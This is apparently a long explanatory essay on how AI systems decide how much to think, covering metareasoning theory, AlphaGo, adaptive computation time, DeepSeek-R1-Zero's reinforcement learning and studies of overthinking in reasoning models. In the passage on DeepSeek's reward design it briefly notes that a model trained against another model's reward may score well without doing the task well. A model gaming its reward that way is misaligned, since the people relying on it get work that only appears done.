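The second part is a bonus for moves that the network rates as likely and the search has rarely explored. A move's bonus shrinks each time the program explores that move and grows slowly while it explores others.

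Suppose c is 1 and there are only two moves. The first has an average result of 0.55, a probability of 0.6 and 80 visits. The second has an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.4 and 20 visits. The bonuses are 0.07 and 0.19, so the scores are 0.62 and 0.69, and the program examines the second move although the first looks better. If the second move's average is still 0.50 after a dozen more simulations, its bonus will have fallen far enough for the program to return to the first.

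When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it by combining a second network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, then updates the averages for the moves that led there. The rule favours promising or uncertain moves, as Russell said, but it has no term for the time another simulation would take or for the chance that the result will change the final choice. Like the bandit rules, it therefore doesn't determine when to stop.

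### Learning a rule for selecting computations

In all these programs, people had designed the rule for selecting computations. Frederick Callaway and other researchers had an agent learn it, as they describe in *Learning to select computations*, which they presented at a conference in 2018. They started from the fact that the benefit of a computation usually lies between two amounts that are easier to calculate. The lower one is the gain if the agent stops immediately afterwards. The higher one is the gain from perfect information. Their agent estimates the value of a computation C as a mixture:

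value of C ≈ w₁ × (gain if C is the last computation) + w₂ × (gain from perfect information) + w₃ × (gain from perfect information about the quantities relevant to C) − w₄ × (cost of C)

The first three weights add up to 1. The agent tries various weights on many practice problems and keeps those that give the best decisions after subtracting a penalty for thinking.

The earlier example with the unknown amounts x and y shows why a mixture helps. Looking up x alone gains nothing, but perfect information is worth 0.5 and a look-up costs 0.1. If we leave out the third term and give the cost a weight of 1, the agent looks up x whenever w₂ is above 0.2. It then looks up y if x is 7 and stops if x is 2, which is the best plan.

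In one test, the agent had to divide simulations among two to five options before choosing one. It scored 0.6535, which was 99.1% of the best possible score of 0.6596. An agent that looked only one step ahead scored 0.60, and one that always thought for as long as possible scored 0.20. When the agent had to plan a path through a small tree of rewards, it achieved 98.4% of the best possible score. For larger trees, nobody knew how close it came to the best possible score, because finding the best policy would have taken more than six hours.

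The method also worked when the time spent on metareasoning was counted. In a simulated emergency, an official had 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado, and each weather simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The method took at most about three milliseconds to choose the next simulation, and it led to better decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities.

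Much of this success depended on what the researchers built in. A general-purpose reinforcement learning method, learning without the formula, scored only 0.58 on the first test despite far more practice. The agent also needed an exact model of its own computations, and the time to calculate the gain from perfect information grew exponentially with the number of unknown quantities.

### Neural networks that ponder

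Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead had the network learn when to stop without calculating the value of computation. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries information forward from each item to the next. It normally updates its internal state once per item, however difficult the item is. Graves let it repeat the update. After each update, an extra output called the halting unit produces a number between 0 and 1, and the network moves on to the next item when these numbers add up to at least 0.99.

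Training adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the loss. Without a charge for computation, the network would tend to keep pondering for as long as possible, so Graves added a penalty:

loss = prediction error + τ × Σ(N + R)

N is the number of updates on an item, and the sum covers every item in the input. The constant τ sets how heavily pondering is penalized. R is 1 minus the sum of the halting numbers from every update but the last. The formula includes R because N changes only in whole steps, and training requires a quantity that it can reduce gradually.

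The exact form of the penalty mattered. Graves also tried treating the halting numbers as probabilities and penalizing the expected number of updates. The trained networks assigned a high probability to stopping early but made their later results so large that these dominated the final output. The penalty stayed low even though the networks still used the extra computation.

In one of Graves's tests, networks had to determine whether a list of up to 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. Without the new method, they were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the method and τ set to 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5%, and the more successful networks used more computation on longer lists. In a sorting task, the error fell from about 12% to 6%, but the best networks needed roughly nine times as much computation.

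The method did little to improve the prediction of ordinary text, but the network did use its time selectively. It spent more time at the spaces between words and longer still at commas and full stops, where a new phrase or sentence was about to begin. It didn't spend extra time on random identification numbers, which are very hard to predict. More thinking would not help with these, so the network was using its time as the theory of the value of computation recommends.

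Graves had to choose τ by hand, and the results were sensitive to it. He noted that someone who knew the financial cost of errors and computing time could set τ in a more principled way. *PonderNet* (2021) pointed out that the training signal that penalized computation was biased because it passed only through the last step.

### Agents that imagine before they act

In 2017, two teams at DeepMind applied neural networks to the meta-level decision problem. In *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to fly a simulated spaceship past as many as five planets. The ship could fire its engines once and had to reach its mothership exactly 11 time steps later. Before firing, the agent could test a manoeuvre on a model that predicted the ship's path, then revise the manoeuvre. After each trial, a part of the agent called the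 manager chose whether to fire or run another trial. They used reinforcement learning to train the manager to minimize the final error plus a penalty for each trial.

With five planets, the average error was 0.583 for an agent that fired without any trials and 0.0683 for one with a perfect simulator and enough trials. The manager learned to run more trials in difficult scenes than in easy ones. With the perfect simulator, this typically made the total loss, including the penalty for trials, 15% lower than with any fixed number of trials. With a model that the agent had learned, the reduction was 11%. Choosing the number of trials helped even when trials carried no penalty, perhaps because the agent could stop once it had found a good manoeuvre.

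Hamrick and colleagues then let the manager choose between two models for each trial, a reliable one and a cruder one. The manager learned to use the reliable model most of the time, unless using it carried a far larger penalty. But only 9% of the versions they trained did better than the best agent with a fixed number of trials. They attributed this partly to the training, which encouraged some randomness in the manager's choices.

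In *Learning model-based planning from scratch* (2017), Pascanu, Li and colleagues gave the ship up to three engine firings, so the agent had to plan a sequence. At each step, the manager could act, imagine an action from the ship's real position, or imagine one from the last position it had imagined. Agents with all three options did better than those that could imagine from only one of the two positions. As the penalty for imagining increased, the agent imagined less and eventually not at all, and it flew less accurately as a result.

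### Why the problem was still open

By 2018, machines could learn to control their thinking and could spend effort roughly in proportion to its value, which are two of the four requirements. The other two were much further off. An agent could choose what to think about, such as which city's weather to simulate, but only within a problem that someone had given it. A typical system also repeated one operation rather than combining different kinds of thinking. The experiment with two models let an agent choose only between two ways of predicting where a spaceship would go, and it produced the least convincing of the DeepMind results.

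Adding more kinds of computation would not have been simple. A designer had to list the available computations in advance, which nobody could do for everyday life, and the learning systems needed practice with each one.

Other researchers also regarded the problem as open. *Learning to select computations* described learning to use computation in an approximately optimal way as "an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence", and described the efficient use of limited computation as the essence of intelligence. It gave the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which had to evaluate 200 million positions a second to narrowly beat Garry Kasparov, who evaluated about three. It cited a 2015 *Science* article for the idea that people think selectively. In that article, Samuel Gershman, Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed computational rationality as a common framework for studying brains,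 minds and machines. Thomas Griffiths, who co-wrote *Learning to select computations*, argued with other colleagues in 2019 that the control of thinking was a central gap in AI. In neural-network research, *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto, 2018) called giving each input the right amount of computation "an open problem".

Much of the field nevertheless made progress without working out how a machine should manage its own thinking. Deep Blue had won with far more computation than its opponent. AlphaGo's networks judged positions so well that the exact rule for directing the search mattered less. Graves considered it "inarguable" that deeper networks performed better, and described making every network very deep as one alternative to his method. Hamrick and colleagues observed that many developers built systems large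 enough for the hardest examples and ran the same computation on the easy ones. This was wasteful, but it spared the developers from having to solve the problem.

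## How did language models learn to steer their own thinking?

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. The amount grows somewhat with the length of the preceding text but doesn't depend on how hard the question is. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). If it has to give its answer in the first token, it uses about as much computation on an olympiad problem as on 1 + 1.

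A chain of thought removes this limit without changing the network. The model can use more computation on a hard question by writing more before it answers.

In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models a puzzle with 3 to 16 variables, two of which determined the results of a series of trials. When DeepSeek-V3 had to name the two variables without writing any steps, its accuracy quickly fell towards chance or zero as the number of variables grew. It did well on all but the hardest logical rules when it could write out its reasoning. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, built from the same base model, stayed close to perfect throughout.

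### Thinking on request

Researchers first got models to write chains of thought by asking for them in the prompt, the text a user gives a model. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues included a few examples in the prompt that showed the intermediate steps. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could have a similar effect without examples.

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) later measured the benefit on questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. Llama 3 8B got 55.5% of the questions right when given five examples that contained only answers. When the examples included reasoning, it got 63.7% right and wrote an average of 148 tokens per question. De Sabbata and colleagues had chosen examples whose length suited the difficulty of the question, so the model could also copy how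 long to think from examples chosen by people.

Other researchers designed more elaborate procedures. One had the model answer a question several times and took the most common answer. Another had it split a problem into simpler questions and solve them in order, and a third had it explore several branches of reasoning and backtrack from the bad ones. People had designed each of these schemes, as they had AlphaGo's, so the methods did not meet the requirement that a system learn to control its own thinking. A 2022 method called STaR came closer. The model wrote its own chains of thought, and researchers trained it on those that led to right answers.

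### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* described such models as a specialized extension of the "think step by step" trick. OpenAI's main change was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model how to use its chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), this training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one wasn't working.

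The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong high school students, with 15 problems that have numerical answers. On the 2024 papers, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74%. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem. OpenAI plotted these gains against computation on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the amount of computation, so a steady rise on the plot means diminishing returns.

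OpenAI did not describe the training algorithm in any detail and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Outsiders could see that o1 performed better but could not examine how it had learned to.

### Training on right answers

DeepSeek published a method for training such a model in January 2025, and a peer-reviewed account by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek's most informative experiment on learned control produced a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only learned to continue text, without first training it on worked examples. Guo and colleagues suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model could discover.

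A short instruction told the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give its answer, but not how to reason. The training questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to check automatically. Each training step worked as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, each with its own chain of thought. The answers differed because the model chose its tokens partly at random.
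2. A program gave each answer a reward. In mathematics this was 1 if the final result matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not. A second reward, with equal weight, encouraged the model to use the markers correctly.
3. The training algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average for the same question.
4. It then adjusted the network to make the tokens in better-than-average answers more likely and those in worse-than-average answers less likely.

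The accuracy reward is an outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is right. Nobody graded the individual reasoning steps.

The algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, the answer's score is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of the 16 answers to a question are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, ignoring the reward for using the markers. Each right answer then scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, it scores 3.87, because success on a question that the model usually fails is more informative. If all 16 are right or all 16 wrong, no answer differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

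Training then adjusts the network to increase

J = E[(1/G) Σ (min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − βD)]

The terms have the following meanings:

- E is the average over questions and groups of answers, and G is the number of answers in a group, here 16.
- ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the adjusted network, divided by its probability under the network that wrote it.
- The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which discourages large changes in a single step. If ε is 0.2, doubling the probability of an answer that scores 1.73 earns 2.08, the same as raising it by 20%.
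- D measures how far the network has moved from a recent copy of itself, and β is a small constant that sets the penalty for moving.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every token gets the same score, including those in a dead end that the model later abandoned. This makes it hard to tell from a single answer which thoughts helped. But R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million answers, and over that many, habits that occur more often in right answers than in wrong ones become more common.

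### What R1-Zero learned

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. On a broader set of competition problems, the model soon got 90–95% of the easier ones right. Its accuracy on the hardest level improved more gradually, from about 55% to 90%.

Its answers also grew steadily longer, although training did not reward length. The model used hundreds or thousands of tokens to check its work and try alternative approaches. DeepSeek counted ten words associated with this behaviour, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as common. Some of this increase may reflect the longer answers.

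In one case, the model was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It had squared both sides twice and reached an awkward fourth-degree equation when it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returned to the original equation and started again. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark where these models reconsider.

DeepSeek also applied the phrase "aha moment" to the training, because the use of "wait" increased suddenly. The word was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. But at step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. That decision may therefore explain part of what looked like a spontaneous change. Scientific American reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model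 Revealed in Landmark Paper* that DeepSeek toned down its descriptions of the model as human-like after comments from *Nature*'s reviewers.

The model also learned when to stop thinking. The marker that ends the reasoning is a token like any other, so training makes it more likely at points where stopping has led to correct answers. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. It used fewer than 7,000 on the easy ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. For a sum such as 1 + 1, it tended to use fewer than 100.

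That last figure is weak evidence that reinforcement learning taught R1 to be brief. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 on thousands of more readable examples before applying reinforcement learning. People and another language model had rewritten these examples, and DeepSeek favoured ones that included reflection and checking. It also added deliberately short solutions to simple sums. DeepSeek warned that R1's "vivid reasoning patterns primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". R1-Zero is the better test of whether a model can learn to control its thinking, because it had no such examples.

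### Did reinforcement learning create these habits?

Two months after DeepSeek's announcement, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned how much of this behaviour was new in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, on 500 competition problems. Before any reinforcement learning, it produced a fair number of passages with words such as "Aha" and "wait". In one, it wrote that it was overthinking and would try again. Nearly all the other base models they tested behaved similarly.

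Liu and colleagues also examined R1-Zero's answers to the same problems. R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model, but its answers that contained reflection were not necessarily more accurate. Reflection may still be useful, since a model may reflect more on harder problems. Counting words such as "wait" is therefore a poor way to measure how well a model controls its reasoning.

Liu and colleagues also objected that the original version of GRPO divides each answer's effect by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers each score −0.58, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000, each token of the longer answer receives a tenth of the penalty given to each token of the shorter one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and wrong answers tend to grow. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed it,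 along with the division by the standard deviation, their model's wrong answers stopped getting longer and the model remained as accurate.

The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't include the division by length, so it is unclear how far this bias affected R1-Zero. Still, longer answers need not contain more reflection. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that most Qwen2.5 models, which many researchers used to reproduce DeepSeek's results, wrote longer answers after reinforcement learning without reflecting more often.

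DeepSeek acknowledged that its base model's original training data contained a lot of reasoning. The web pages in that data included many answers by OpenAI's models. To test whether this explained the results, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released in August 2024, before o1 existed. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. A large improvement therefore didn't require exposure to the output of reasoning models. But DeepSeek reported only accuracy for this experiment, so the results don't show where backtracking and checking came from.

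The starting model still matters a lot. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed to improve meaningfully on the AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Reinforcement learning also has nothing to reward if a model never produces a right answer.

The evidence best fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly selected and strengthened habits that the base model had picked up from text. This weakens the claim that reinforcement learning invented those habits, but it barely weakens the claim that the model learned to control its thinking. People also pick up ways of thinking from others, then learn through practice when to use each one. No designer wrote a rule for when R1-Zero should check a result, abandon an approach or stop, yet its use of these options changed as its accuracy rose.

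But it learned them from questions whose answers a program could check. Guo and colleagues say it is hard to construct a reliable reward for tasks such as writing. If another model provides the reward, the model in training may find ways to score well without doing the task well. DeepSeek therefore relied on human-made examples for such tasks and used reinforcement learning only briefly. Russell wanted machines to manage their thinking in the real world, where it is often harder to recognize a good decision.

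### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

DeepSeek had also tried to adapt AlphaGo's approach. It had a model divide its answers into smaller parts so that a program could search through the possible continuations. A second network, the value model, estimated how promising each partial answer was. DeepSeek planned to train both networks on the answers the search found, then repeat the process with the improved versions.

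Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so the search became unmanageable. DeepSeek limited the number of continuations from each point, which helped, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. AlphaGo had also improved because its value model's estimates of positions improved, and DeepSeek could not get a similar cycle to work for text. It found that tree search could still help a model answer questions if a good value model was already available, and it cautioned that its failure did not prove the approach unworkable.

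*DeepSeek-R1* explains that a partial answer is a poor guide to whether the final answer will be right, because a model that reflects may later revise or contradict what it has written. PPO, which DeepSeek considered as an alternative to GRPO, needs a value model to predict the outcome from a partial answer. GRPO avoids such predictions by comparing finished answers with one another.

Russell and Wefald's rule had the same difficulty because it requires a forecast of each computation's value. DeepSeek made progress without forecasting the value of individual thoughts.

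### Reasoning as a meta-level decision problem

Training a reasoning model has much the same structure as the meta-level decision problem. Liu and colleagues describe writing an answer as a Markov decision process. The state is the question and the text so far, and each action adds a token. The process ends when the model produces an end marker or runs out of space. De Sabbata and colleagues make the connection to metareasoning explicit by treating the reasoning tokens as computations and the possible answers as actions.

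| Meta-level decision problem | Reasoning model trained like R1-Zero |
|---|---|
| State: the results of the computations so far | The question and the text written so far |
| Next computation | The next token of reasoning |
| Decision to stop | The token that ends the reasoning |
| Action | The answer |
| Value of the action | 1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong |
| Cost of a computation | None |

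A single token is a very small computation, so checking a result or trying another method usually takes dozens or hundreds of tokens, most of which have no value on their own. An agent that looked only one step ahead would therefore fail, as in the earlier example with x and y. Training on complete answers avoids this problem because it rewards every token in a sequence that succeeds as a whole.

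The arrangement also avoids the regress of thinking about how to think. In a reasoning model, the same run of the network that continues a calculation also determines whether the next token will be another step, a change of approach or the end of the reasoning, so there is no separate controller that needs its own computing time. Almost all the computation needed to develop this control takes place during training.

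The model also doesn't have to calculate the value of a computation. As in Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, only the results count, but reinforcement learning searches by trial and error and isn't guaranteed to find the best program.

### A reward with no price on thinking

The last row of the table shows the important difference from the theory. In the version by Hay, Russell and colleagues, each computation lowers the agent's utility by an amount c. Training on outcome reward alone sets c to zero.

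Suppose one way of reasoning uses 500 tokens and is right 90% of the time, while another uses 20,000 and is right 90.1% of the time. Outcome reward favours the second. Subtracting just 0.00001 per token would reverse the ranking, giving the first a score of 0.895 and the second 0.701.

Unlike the value of a computation, the reward also doesn't depend on whether thinking was necessary. De Sabbata and colleagues measure that value by comparing the probability of the right answer before and after the model reasons. If the model would have answered correctly straight away, a long chain of thought adds almost nothing by this measure but still earns the full outcome reward of 1.

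The only direct constraint is the length limit. An answer that reaches the limit before giving a result cannot earn the reward for accuracy, but below the limit, extra tokens carry no direct penalty. R1-Zero's answers jumped in length and accuracy when DeepSeek raised the limit, which suggests that the old limit had been holding the model back. Some training algorithms do discourage length indirectly. DeepSeek noted that PPO, unlike GRPO, penalizes a model for each token that departs from its earlier behaviour, which may keep answers short.

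A model can still learn to stop well before the limit, because long reasoning may introduce errors or become repetitive. Outcome reward favours stopping if continuing makes a right answer less likely, but it doesn't discourage further reasoning that is merely useless.

Hu and colleagues argue that models can learn to use effort efficiently even when the reward doesn't take effort into account. When their puzzle had few variables, models usually tested pairs of variables one by one. As the number of variables grew, models more often went through the trials and eliminated the pairs each trial ruled out. They did this less often, or hardly at all, for logical rules under which a trial eliminated few pairs. Their reasoning grew steadily longer as the number of variables and trials increased.

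These adjustments are sensible, but they don't show that the models were weighing benefits against drawbacks. A puzzle with more variables takes more text to solve even if length plays no part in the model's choices. The versions that DeepSeek and Qwen's developers had not trained as reasoning models changed strategy in a similar way.

DeepSeek judged that R1 adapted its effort to the problem but still sometimes reasoned too much about simple questions. The company expected the difference in effort between easy and hard questions to grow if training explicitly included allocating a token budget.

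## Do reasoning models think for the right length of time?

DeepSeek-R1 wrote more on hard problems than on easy ones. This is consistent with the requirement that a system spend effort in proportion to its value, but does not show that the model meets it. To meet it, a model must reason only as long as the expected improvement in its answer is worth the extra tokens. Researchers have tested this by comparing models' effort with people's, and by cutting the reasoning short to see what the rest contributed.

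### A yardstick from psychology

Psychologists ask the same question about people. Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, is a method for working out how a mind with limited time and mental capacity ought to think. Oh and Gobet (2025) explain in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* that the method treats these limits as part of the problem the mind must solve, rather than as a departure from rationality. It judges thinking by the value of computation, the same quantity that Russell and Wefald used for machines.

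Callaway and colleagues applied the method to memory in 2024. People often feel that they know a name before they can recall it. In the researchers' model, people use this feeling to keep searching when the name is likely to come and give up when it isn't. They should therefore spend little time on names that come at once or that they probably never learned, and the most time on names they are likely to recall, but only slowly.

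The right length of time also depends on whether there is a penalty for thinking longer. *Pause before action* simulated people's decisions and found that a longer pause was never worse when there was no penalty. When the penalty grew steadily over time, there was a best moment to stop, as in Horvitz's formula. A model trained on outcome reward alone is like the simulated people in the first case, because it faces no penalty for thinking longer.

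### Effort rises with difficulty

In November 2025 the journal *PNAS* published a comparison of models with people by Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking*, they gave people and models the same problems, timed the people to the millisecond and counted the models' reasoning tokens. They didn't time the models because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on its effort.

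The seven types of problem included arithmetic, syllogisms, judgements about causes and puzzles from the ARC challenge. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Arithmetic took both people and models the least effort, and ARC puzzles took them the most.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports the correlation between people's times on problems and the token counts of DeepSeek-R1, the study's main model. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Among problems of the same type, the correlation averaged 0.57, which means that people's times account for about a third of the variation in token counts within a typical type. Among the averages for the seven types, the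 correlation was 0.97, but that figure rests on only seven points.

Arthur (2026) notes in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* that the result also held for five other models. Arthur was concerned that a model might learn which forms of syllogism are hard and write more when it sees them, so Arthur used short stories that give no such clue. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The reader must decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance.

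Arthur collected answers from 120 people on 160 of these stories. After allowing for the length of the text, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when Arthur asked it to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.33, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Some of the match with people may therefore come from writing out the steps, whether or not reinforcement learning taught the model to do so.

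Other evidence that effort follows difficulty doesn't depend on human response times. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of thinking, token use rose roughly exponentially with question difficulty for essentially every model. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test of ten models on 40 tasks, each in 30 versions of increasing difficulty. Despite the headline, most models thought longer about the harder versions, although all ten misjudged the effort needed for two questions combined. However, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match between token use and human response times for judgements about made-up words, though OpenAI's o4-mini did show one.

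### Why difficulty is a poor measure of value

More thinking is worthwhile only if it is likely to improve the answer, and that isn't always so for hard problems. Suppose a model could spend 5,000 tokens on each of three problems.

| Problem | Chance of a right answer without reasoning | Chance after 5,000 tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 99% | 1 point |
| Moderately hard | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
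| Nearly hopeless | 1% | 2% | 1 point |

If using 5,000 tokens is justified only by a gain of at least five points of accuracy, the model should reason only about the moderately hard problem. A model that matched its effort perfectly to difficulty would instead use the most tokens on the nearly hopeless one.

A letter published in *PNAS* in March 2026 gives evidence of this gap, although it mainly disputed the claim that models and people reason alike. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, varied how much gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, reasoned about six of the seven tasks, from no reasoning to high effort. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six, so reasoning had little value for this model on those tasks, however closely its length matched human thinking times.

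Vankov and colleagues also found that the model used about as many tokens to add two-digit numbers as to add single-digit ones, while people took longer with the larger numbers. The researchers suggested that models write more on hard problems because developers trained them on examples in which hard problems had long solutions.

Hu and Wang tested this further with gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b. They compared simpler sums with harder ones, such as sums of two numbers with sums of three. The harder sums took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, which a general habit of writing at length would not easily explain. They also cite an earlier experiment on models that learned by imitating the text of reasoning models. The average correlation with human times was 0.64 for the original models and 0.34 for the imitators. If models simply copied the length of their examples, the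 imitators should have had a higher correlation.

Hu and Wang agree with Vankov and colleagues, however, on the value of the reasoning. Changing the effort setting had little effect on accuracy or, especially in arithmetic, on the number of tokens. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting works as an upper limit and that the model learns during training how to distribute its effort. The effort it spent varied with small differences in difficulty, even on tasks where that effort changed few answers.

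In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang controlled for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same ARC puzzle in the *PNAS* data. On average, people who solved a puzzle had thought about it for longer than people who got it wrong, whereas models used more tokens when they got it wrong. On a logarithmic scale of effort, correct attempts were 0.24 higher than wrong ones for people and 0.27 lower for models. The models' wrong attempts also contained more expressions of doubt, even after Wang adjusted for length.

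One explanation, from Wang's title, is that people give up on puzzles they can't solve while models carry on. Giving up saves effort if success is unlikely. But some people may have failed because they gave up, so the result does not show that people correctly judged the value of thinking.

The data also contain only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so comparing right and wrong answers to the same puzzle means comparing different models, and weaker models may also use more tokens. Wang therefore compared each model's failures with its own successes, adjusting for difficulty. The four models with enough data still used more tokens when they failed. On another task, the models' correct answers were longer, but each model had made only a handful of mistakes.

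### Reasoning past the answer

Xingyu Chen and colleagues drew attention to overthinking in December 2024 with *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. They found that models like o1 often continued after reaching a solution, particularly on simple problems, with little gain in accuracy. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) tested models on questions about images and found that reasoning roughly doubled the typical number of tokens that smaller models used on easy questions, where it helped least. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that higher effort settings often bring only small gains in accuracy, and that reasoning typically made up about 95% of the cost of an answer across the reasoning models it covers.

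This kind of average can't show where the useful part of a chain of thought ended. Three studies from 2026 looked for that point by stopping models at different stages and checking what they would have answered.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, split each chain of thought at its line breaks. After each piece, they added a sentence in which the model announced that it had suddenly found the answer, which made it answer immediately. They then identified the earliest point at which the model answered correctly. They called any reasoning after that point verbose overthinking if the model's final answer was still right, and harmful overthinking if it was wrong.

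They mainly tested five models that reason about images, using six benchmarks. Stopping each model at its first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly ten percentage points on average. Many of the questions that a model could solve needed no written reasoning. The results were similar for two models tested on text-only benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and the 2025 AIME.

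| Model and test | Accuracy at full length | Accuracy if stopped at the first right answer | Average steps at full length | Average steps if stopped there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 126 | 29 |
| Qwen3, AIME | 58.3% | 91.7% | 373 | 30 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177 | 31 |
| InternS1, AIME | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514 | 145 |

These gains are an upper limit because identifying the first right answer requires already knowing the answer. The method also counts lucky guesses. A model that switches among four options for more than a hundred steps will probably give the right one at some point, even without good grounds.

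Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should make harmful overthinking more common in multiple-choice questions. In their tests with images it was less common, at 11% of the questions that a model had solved at some point, compared with 24% when the model had to produce its own answer. The reply is fair, and a pure guess will hardly ever be right on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But a model may also try several candidate answers as it works and briefly land on the right one without having solved the problem.

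Another model classified the errors in 4,842 harmful cases. Most were faulty logic or misreadings of images. Arithmetic was not the leading cause for any model on any benchmark. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It later changed its answer to herring, although its own explanation was that herring would increase.

Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping the models once their answer had stayed the same for five steps in a row. This cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. A model may move from a right answer to a wrong one and later recover, and stopping it in between makes the error permanent.

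### Right answers that models abandon

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tracked how the answers of two 32-billion-parameter models, s1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, changed as the thinking budget increased from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. When a model tried to finish early, they added "Wait" to make it continue. When it reached the budget, they made it answer. They counted each change from a wrong answer to a right one as a positive flip and each change from right to wrong as a negative flip.

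On 60 AIME problems, the R1 model's reported accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. Starting at about 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The best budget also depended on the problem's difficulty. On another set of mathematics problems, it was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest and about 7,500 for the hardest.

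The researchers read 80 of the negative flips. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. In one of these, it correctly counted 220 possibilities, then questioned whether it had counted some twice and changed its answer to 198. In another 16 cases, the model tried a second method and made a mistake carrying it out. The remaining ten were mostly repetition that ended in a different answer.

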